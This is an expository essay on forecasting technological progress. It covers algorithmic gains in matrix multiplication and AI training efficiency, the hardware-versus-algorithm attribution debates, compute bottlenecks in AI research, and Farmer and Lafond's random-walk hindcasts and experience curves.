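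Going from 49 to 48 multiplications lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, which saves about 12 per cent of the multiplications for matrices with 4,096 rows. The additions cancel out this gain at any realistic size. For matrices with N rows, the version by Dumas and colleagues with the fewest operations takes about 7 × N^2.792, while Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz had already reduced Strassen's method to about 5 × N^2.807. If a program used either method all the way down to single numbers, the new one would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 7 billion rows.

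Counting the mathematicians working on 4-by-4 matrices would have given a forecaster little warning of the 2025 result, because that result depended on language models that other people had developed for other purposes. The version with ordinary fractions followed within weeks because the mathematics it needed was almost 50 years old.

### Dividing the credit

When programs and machines improve together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to separate the two contributions in five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance it explained. They then repeated the analysis on the changes between consecutive observations, which removes the shared upward trend.

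| Field | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | Success rate up by 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

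Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing accounts for at least about half of the improvement in every field. They point out that engineers run experiments to check that more computing helps, and that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it otherwise. This is good evidence that computing matters, but the identification problem makes it hard to say how much. Removing the shared trend also makes most of the correlations much weaker, though Thompson and colleagues note that this is a demanding test, since programmers may take time to make full use of new machines.

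In chess, computing power was measured by the number of positions a program examines per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code. Tests of the same program at different speeds suggest that doubling the speed adds between 30 and about 100 rating points, depending on the program and the rating list. Computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, a little less than half a doubling, which would add between 14 and 46 points. Ratings rose by about 38 points a year. The data are therefore consistent both with Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half of the gain and with hardware having contributed all of it.

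The calendar year alone explains 94 per cent of the variation in BP's computing power, so the oil data can barely separate the effect of computing from the effect of time. This matters because oil gets harder to find as companies use up the easy sites. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study three other companies but left them out because their data were missing or unreliable.

Protein folding, or predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has the highest figure in the last column. But that figure comes from only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers checked reported how much computing they had used. The five include DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which used new methods as well as more computing. In a test described in an appendix, another group gave its existing program ten times more computing, and scores on the hardest proteins rose by 0.3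 points according to the table of results, or by 3 per cent according to the text. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the main analysis, so better methods probably account for much of the difference.

More data would not completely solve this problem, because a better method may be useful only on a faster machine. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 200 × n log₂ n. An old computer can run a million steps in the time available, and a new one can run 10 billion. The table gives the largest problem that each combination of method and computer can solve.

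| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | 1,000 items | 550 items |
| New computer | 100,000 items | 2.4 million items |

Together, the new computer and the new method increase the size of the largest solvable problem 2,400-fold. If the computer arrives first, it adds a factor of 100 and the method adds a factor of 24. If the method arrives first, nobody uses it until the new computer appears, and the whole gain then looks like progress in hardware. On a logarithmic scale, the computer's share of the gain is therefore 59 per cent or 100 per cent, depending only on which arrives first.

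Something similar happened in Go. In 2006, programs began to judge a move by playing many semi-random games from the resulting position and counting the wins. The estimated chance of winning is typically off by about 16 percentage points after 10 games, which is too inaccurate to separate good moves from mediocre ones, and by half a point after 10,000 games. The method would have been little use on 1970s computers. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge that algorithms depend on hardware in this way when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

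As in AI, faster machines may also help researchers find better methods. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore until hardware improves. He predicted that methods for parallel computers would keep improving at the old pace, because parallel hardware had kept improving while gains in single-processor speed had slowed. His explanation is plausible for chess programs and solvers, which developers improve by running many tests. It fits Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families less well, since improvements became rarer after the 1970s while processor speeds were still rising quickly.

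### Forecasting from these records

Sherry and Thompson's data suggest that, for a randomly chosen problem with a million items, there are roughly even odds of little or no improvement and a 30 per cent chance of improvement faster than hardware. These figures cover the whole period since 1940, and progress has slowed since the 1970s, so a forecaster should probably lower the odds of rapid progress.

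A forecaster who knows which problem she is forecasting should first check whether anyone has proved a limit on how fast it can be solved. For sorting by comparison, the limit rules out any large improvement. For matrix multiplication, the only proven general limit that is simple to state is an exponent of 2, which leaves a lot of room for improvement in theory. For many problems that still take exponential time, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, though most specialists doubt that one exists.

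The chance of improvement also depends on the current method. On average since 1940, a family whose best method took about n³ steps had a 1.55 per cent chance each year of moving to about n². Over 20 years, that gives a 27 per cent chance of a millionfold gain on a problem with a million items. If no other improvement is possible, there is a 73 per cent chance of no gain. The average gain on a logarithmic scale is about 40-fold, but a forecast of smooth growth to 40-fold would be wrong in both cases.

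Extending the trend for a few years is more reasonable for programs that combine many techniques, such as chess engines and optimisation software. But neither Grace nor Sherry and Thompson measured the research effort behind the improvements, so their figures support only unconditional forecasts. A forecast conditional on research effort requires estimates like those for Stockfish.

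## Training methods for AI and their dependence on computing scale

Researchers have to train a neural network to find out how many operations it needs to reach a given accuracy, because they can't calculate the number in advance as they can for sorting a list. They therefore compare two training methods by the compute each needs to reach the same result. If an old method needs 10^20 operations and a new one gets the same score with 2.5 × 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

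*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with C ÷ f(C). If f has the same value for every C, a gain measured on a small model also applies to the largest ones. If f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and no single number describes it. Merge sort is scale-dependent because it saves more computation on longer lists. The gain can also be undefined, because some old methods could not match the new result with any amount of compute.

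### Early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network for labelling photographs. They rebuilt 15 popular models from public code and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the choice of performance target alone could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by a factor of about ten. Later methods appear to save little compute when the target is easy enough for early models to reach with a little more, but nearly all of it when the target is so hard that early models might need an almost unlimited amount.

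Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than 100 vision models, relating accuracy to compute, the number of training images and the calendar year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. To estimate how much each factor contributed to better accuracy, they changed the methods, compute and data from old to new in every possible order and averaged the results. Better methods accounted for 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 44 per cent from AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer, which also gained a lot from extra compute and images.

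Anson Ho and his co-authors applied a similar approach to hundreds of language models. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute required halving roughly every eight months. People usually quote this as a threefold improvement per year, although 22,000-fold over 11 years is closer to 2.5-fold per year.

This estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, the data can't show how much each contributed to their success. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be much faster or much slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho called this a potentially devastating rebuttal and said growth might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated.

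The statistical models also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu mentioned a reason to doubt this. Andrej Karpathy had tried a miniature Vision Transformer with the same compute as a 1989 network, and it performed badly, although large Vision Transformers are very accurate.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

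| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, the function each unit applies to its input | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
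| Recent schedules for shrinking the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, while multiplying the individual losses gave an expected drop of 3.55-fold. For all the changes they measured, including the move to Transformers from an older type of network, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the individual gains.

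Their explanation is that modern components suit each other. Putting one old part in a modern network creates a mismatch that nobody would have chosen to build, so removing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, while measuring the gain from individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

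Some important inventions were too hard to test in such a small network, so Gundlach and colleagues used other people's estimates. Better training data might add a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into pieces about 1.6, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each word about 2. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

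*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similarly modest result from a larger model. Josephson's team added three well-known improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Both experiments suggest that most of the 22,000-fold gain, if it was real, came from something that has little effect in small models.

### Gains that grow with compute

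Before 2017, the best language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one piece at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. A Transformer instead compares all the pieces of a passage with each other directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. For each type, they plotted the lowest error achieved at each level of compute, after subtracting an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. On a logarithmic scale, the points for each type lay close to a straight line, and the Transformers' line was steeper. Tenfold more compute cut the remaining error by about 19 per cent for Transformers and 14 per cent for LSTMs.

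Because the lines diverge, the gain depends on where one measures it. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a lower error it needed 29 times as much. Extending the lines to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. By contrast, neither restoring the four older components nor replacing AdamW with the simpler rule changed the Transformers' slope much.

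The other scale-dependent change was a new way of dividing a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and used their rule to train the model Chinchilla.

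Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule, instead of running an experiment. By this formula, the two rules are about equally good at 10^19 operations. The Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a leading model's compute in 2023, and by a factor of about 18 at 10^24. These savings assume that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

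Putting everything together, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at 2023 compute.

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for a little over 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in the total gain, or 88 per cent. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Hardware would gain 32-fold in ten years by doubling every two years, so a researcher with a small budget may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

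The large figures are extrapolations, so these results need considerable caution. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 operations, about 1/100,000 of the 2023 figure, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent larger or smaller, with the lines held in place at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485 to about 36,000. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI describes, extended the lines to 10^23 operations and got a total of more than 20,000. Ho suggests that scale dependence may itself change with scale, in which case a straight line would not fit.

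The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers had spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and few had tried with LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The 88 per cent share is more reliable than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slopes, but it covers only the changes they counted. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and better data could explain much of that difference.

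### What happens if growth in compute slows

Suppose the gain from one new method doubles with each tenfold rise in compute, and nobody invents anything else. Leading models' compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The gain then grows each year by a factor of

2^(log₁₀ 4.1) = 1.53

An analyst who compares each year's models with the old method will conclude that algorithms are improving by 53 per cent a year, even though researchers have discovered nothing new since the first year. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same formula gives an apparent improvement of 13 per cent a year (2^(log₁₀ 1.5) ≈ 1.13).

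Suppose a forecaster treats the two trends as separate. To predict effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain, she adds the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If she expects growth in compute to slow, she lowers that rate and leaves the gain's rate at 1.53.

| Yearly growth in compute | True yearly growth in efficiency | Her forecast for effective compute after 5 years | Actual result |
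|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 1.53-fold | 9,700-fold | 9,700-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 1.13-fold | 64-fold | 14-fold |
| None | None | 8.4-fold | No change |

As in Nordhaus's learning-curve example, the error appears only when the growth rate changes. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, her forecast is 4.5 times too high. If compute stops growing, she still predicts an eightfold gain, but no gain occurs.

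This simplified example resembles what Gundlach and colleagues found. They calculated that, if compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency of the latest Transformers relative to LSTMs will grow by about 63 per cent a year, or about 2.2-fold for each tenfold rise in compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are twice as efficient however much compute is used, so their relative efficiency doesn't grow. A published rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless readers know which older method it was measured against.

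Cunningham and colleagues think that Gundlach's results rule out the usual formula, in which capability depends on algorithms multiplied by compute. They give an extreme alternative, in which an algorithm helps only up to the limit of the available compute:

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing until compute grows too.

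They also suggest, in reply, that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. In that case the 1.13 in the example would be too pessimistic. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no record of how fast the leading companies improve methods when their compute stops growing. Until then, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should probably assume that algorithmic progress will slow too, but not that it will stop.

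### Experiments

Compute also affects which methods researchers discover, because they can rarely tell whether an idea works without training models to test it. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experimental work. This share does not seem unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. "Experimental" here covers any training that didn't directly produce a released model, so it includes abandoned models as well as tests of new ideas, and nobody has published a detailed breakdown.

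Small experiments can miss the best ideas. A laboratory comparing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's at 10^19 operations would have found that they performed almost equally well. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models he had tested. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to Transformers that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little at first, but it became important when models grew.

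How much a shortage of experiments would slow progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for it, for example by designing better tests. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the cost of a researcher rises by 1 per cent relative to the cost of compute, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but when it is below 1, progress requires both, and adding only researchers eventually stops helping.

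In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates how much progress could speed up if compute stayed fixed while the supply of researchers became unlimited. He assumes the two inputs start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, progress could be at most twice as fast as today. With 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, the limit is between five and six times today's speed, and with 0.83 it is 32 times. At 1 or above there is no limit.

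Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then tested how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

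If researchers need raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them good substitutes. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero and means that researchers can't replace experiments at all. Each operation became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of them per employee, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

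The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent, unless the two sources define research differently. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each year, so the second result depends entirely on changes in staff numbers and prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first result isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated chip prices differently.

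Both later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and others, in which they call these findings inconclusive. They propose giving teams within a company randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

Davidson argues from history that algorithmic progress does not require experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Over the past ten years, the compute used by the largest models grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size were possible. If such experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. He thinks that researchers can learn from smaller tests and that better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories'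 "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago.

Scale dependence weakens Davidson's argument for another reason. Even if companies are discovering fewer new methods, measured efficiency can keep rising because they use existing methods in larger models. The steady trend is therefore poor evidence that the rate of discovery did not fall. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about where the gains came from, discovery may have slowed after 2017 without any sign of it in the measurements.

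### Why recent estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Ho's eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a figure of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho's figure describes training, Amodei's is an impression, and the third is based on what customers pay.

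Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. For each score on a combined index of AI tests, it fits a line to the compute used by successive models that reached the score with less than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to some scores, chosen by judgment, was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

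| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Methods at the compute of leading models, compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and co-authors | About 3-fold | Initial training, averaged over hundreds of models, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5-fold | All stages of training |
| Epoch AI | About 10-fold (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | Ho's 2026 judgment for all stages of training |
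| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a fixed capability, 2023–2025 |

Only the first row deals specifically with leading models, and only the last isolates catching up. Cunningham and colleagues quote Gundlach's estimate as 2.5-fold, but the current version of Gundlach's paper gives 2.1. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and finds even slower progress, about 1.6-fold a year.

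Some of the disagreement is about what counts as training. Most older estimates cover only the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now also put a lot of compute into later stages, such as teaching models to reason step by step. Ho tried to include these stages in the tenfold estimate, but companies have published too little about them for anyone to measure a trend.

Catching up can also be faster because the leaders have already done some of the work. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain was possible only because Google had already trained BERT. Researchers can also collect data for tasks that the leaders have shown to be possible. Epoch AI cites an argument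 by Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. This could explain why models kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little.

The highest estimated rates are also the least reliable. Fitting a line to a few models has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. MIRI's analysis must exclude closed models whose compute is unknown, so some of its trend lines start from models such as xAI's Grok 3. In a discussion of the MIRI post, its author agreed that this was a weakness but expected the exclusions to make the estimate too low, not too high. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes catching up look easier than it is.

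Ho doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain his own best guess, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but their designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. A direct comparison gives a lower rate of between twofold and fivefold a year, which Epoch AI calculated from the open model gpt-oss-20b. That model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge.

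The right rate depends on what is being forecast. A forecaster predicting when a small company could reproduce today's best model needs a catch-up rate. At threefold a year, the compute required falls 100-fold in about four years, while at 60-fold it takes just over one. A forecaster predicting how good the best models will be in 2030 needs the rate of gain at the leaders' scale, because the leaders have no better model to copy or distil. Using the 60-fold rate there would assume that the leaders can improve on their own work as quickly as others can imitate it.

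## How well past trends have predicted progress

A forecaster who extrapolates a rate of progress has to decide how many years to extend it and how much error to expect. She can learn both by comparing past outcomes with hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at an earlier date. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and milk. They used no information about research effort, production or physical limits, so their results show how well a forecaster can do by treating progress as exogenous.

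### Shocks that add up

Farmer and Lafond worked with the natural logarithm of cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line. In their model,

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

The drift μ (mu) is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K.

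This model is a random walk, so shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises the cost by 20 per cent this year, the expected cost in every later year is also 20 per cent higher. Forecasters more often fit a straight line through all the data and expect the cost to return to it. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To estimate the drift, Farmer and Lafond averaged the latest m yearly changes. A forecast for τ (tau) years ahead can then go wrong because of new shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance of the error, for a total of K²τ. It can also go wrong because old shocks have distorted the estimated drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

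variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If K is 0.2 and the forecaster has 20 past changes, the variance at ten years is 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 0.6. The standard deviation is 0.77, or a factor of e^0.77, which is about 2.2. The true cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the forecast. At twenty years, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 20) = 1.6, and the factor is 3.5. Beyond twenty years, error in the estimated drift adds more to the variance than new shocks do. A longer record would reduce that error.

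### The hindcasts

In most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only six years of data, or five yearly changes. They forecast each of the next twenty years for which they had data, then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

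They concluded that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In the corrected model, each year's change includes a new shock plus a fraction θ (theta) of the previous year's shock. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. In the example above, it raises the ten-year factor from 2.2 to about 2.8 and the twenty-year factor from 3.5 to about 5.5.

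That value calls for some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors it was meant to explain. When they measured the correlation in each technology's record and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which predicts smaller errors than they observed. They acknowledge that θ probably differs between technologies and that their records are too short to measure it well. The size of the errors is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

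The table applies the corrected formula to five of their technologies, again with 20 past changes.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Noise (K) | Forecast fall over ten years | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 330-fold | Factor of 5.3 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 150-fold | Factor of 3.5 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 90-fold | Factor of 7.2 |
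| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 2.2 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.1 |

Fast-improving technologies are noisier. On average, K is about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A forecast that transistors will get much cheaper is still safer than the same forecast for solar panels, because the expected improvement in transistors is so much larger than the error. Solar panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. The model's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 5 per cent chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

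These errors are large enough to hide a strong dependence on research. In the earlier example of a hiring freeze, the technology improved 14-fold in ten years instead of 33-fold, a 2.4-fold shortfall. With a K of 0.2, that is about one standard deviation, so a forecaster would probably attribute it to chance. The hindcasts therefore show that a trend can be useful, but not that it would continue after a cut in research, because they test it only under the changes in research effort that happened to occur.

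Some departures from a trend are too large to be explained by chance. Extending the 2001–2007 trend in the cost of sequencing a genome gave a forecast for January 2011 that was 85 times too high. With the noise typical of a technology improving that fast, the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.7-fold, so the error was about four and a half standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond included DNA sequencing in their data and still found little sign that extreme errors were more common than their model predicts. New machines that transform a field within three years are apparently rare, at least among the technologies they studied.

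### Time or experience

Farmer and Lafond's model is a version of the generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall with time regardless of production. The main alternative to such a time trend is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever produced. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the price of solar panels has fallen by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production.

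Lafond and colleagues compared the two rules on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from the earlier study. They gave the experience curve a large advantage by using each industry's actual production in the years being forecast, but it still did only slightly better. When one rule forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. In 2013, Béla Nagy and his co-authors had also found that the two rules performed almost equally well, using similar data and a model in which costs return to a fixed trend.

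Forecasts based on the calendar year and forecasts based on cumulative production are similar because production in most of these industries grew exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r a year, and each unit of that rise changes the logarithm of cost by ω, then the logarithm of cost changes by ωr a year. For solar panels, r was 0.318 and ω was −0.380, which gives a yearly change of −0.121. Lafond and colleagues found the same yearly change when they measured it directly from prices.

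Yearly swings in production do little to help distinguish the rules. One year's output is a small part of everything produced so far, so the growth of cumulative production is much steadier. If production grows by 10 per cent a year with random yearly swings of about 20 per cent, the growth of cumulative production typically varies by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

The two forecasts differ when production stops following its past trend, for example because a government subsidises a product or a market collapses. The time-trend forecast stays the same, while the experience-curve forecast changes in proportion to the growth of cumulative production. The experience curve is therefore more useful for policy, provided that experience causes costs to fall. As Nordhaus's example showed, the curve can fit past data perfectly even if experience has no effect on costs.

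Forecasting cost with an experience curve also requires a forecast of production, which may be harder to extrapolate than cost. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power's growth trend continued, it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027, though they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024, solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is a minority of energy use.

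### A test from the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, an economist needs production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered ships and aircraft to fight the war, not because prices had fallen. Output rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell, whereas output of most civilian products follows a smooth exponential path.

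The labour needed to build each of Ford's M-20 armoured cars kept falling even after production slowed. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. On a logarithmic scale, labour per vehicle fell in nearly a straight line against the total number built, as Wright's law predicts. If it had depended on the current rate of production, it should have risen when output dropped.

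Data on one vehicle can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, because both kept increasing. The researchers therefore collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, overall changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. Comparing products whose output grew at different rates over the same months shows how much of the fall in cost is associated with experience. The researchers concluded that experience and a general time trend had contributed about equally to the fall.

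The wartime study is better evidence than a civilian experience curve because cheaper weapons did little to increase demand. But "experience" in the study includes anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, such as new equipment or research on it. Peter Thompson's work on Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessels, attributes most of their productivity gains to equipment rather than practice. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber factory stopped rising when production slowed, unlike at Ford. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products.

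The time trend is exogenous only to each product. If an aircraft factory learned a better method from a shipyard, or every factory benefited from the same wartime research, the improvement would count as part of the trend. Half of the average cost decline would therefore probably not have happened without the war. The study shows that increasing the output of one product can make it cheaper, but usually by less than a simple experience curve suggests.

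The difference could matter for a forecast. The table shows what a $1 solar panel would cost after ten years under three assumptions about why its price fell in the past. The middle column uses the wartime study's equal split only as an illustration, because solar panels may differ from military equipment.

| Growth rate of cumulative production | Time trend only | Half time, half experience | Experience only |
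|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | $0.30 | $0.22 | $0.16 |
| Unchanged | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Half the old rate | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.55 |

### Which technologies have long records

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their records showed no statistically significant improvement. The excluded technologies included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 per cent a year. Excluding them makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would improve.

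Suppose a product's price falls by about 5 per cent a year for ten years and then rises by about 5 per cent a year for ten more. If a forecaster extended the trend from the tenth year, the actual price in the twentieth would be about 2.7 times the forecast. But the product shows no improvement over the whole record, so the selection rule would exclude it, along with the forecast error. A fairer test would select technologies at each forecast date by their improvement up to then and keep them regardless of what happened next.

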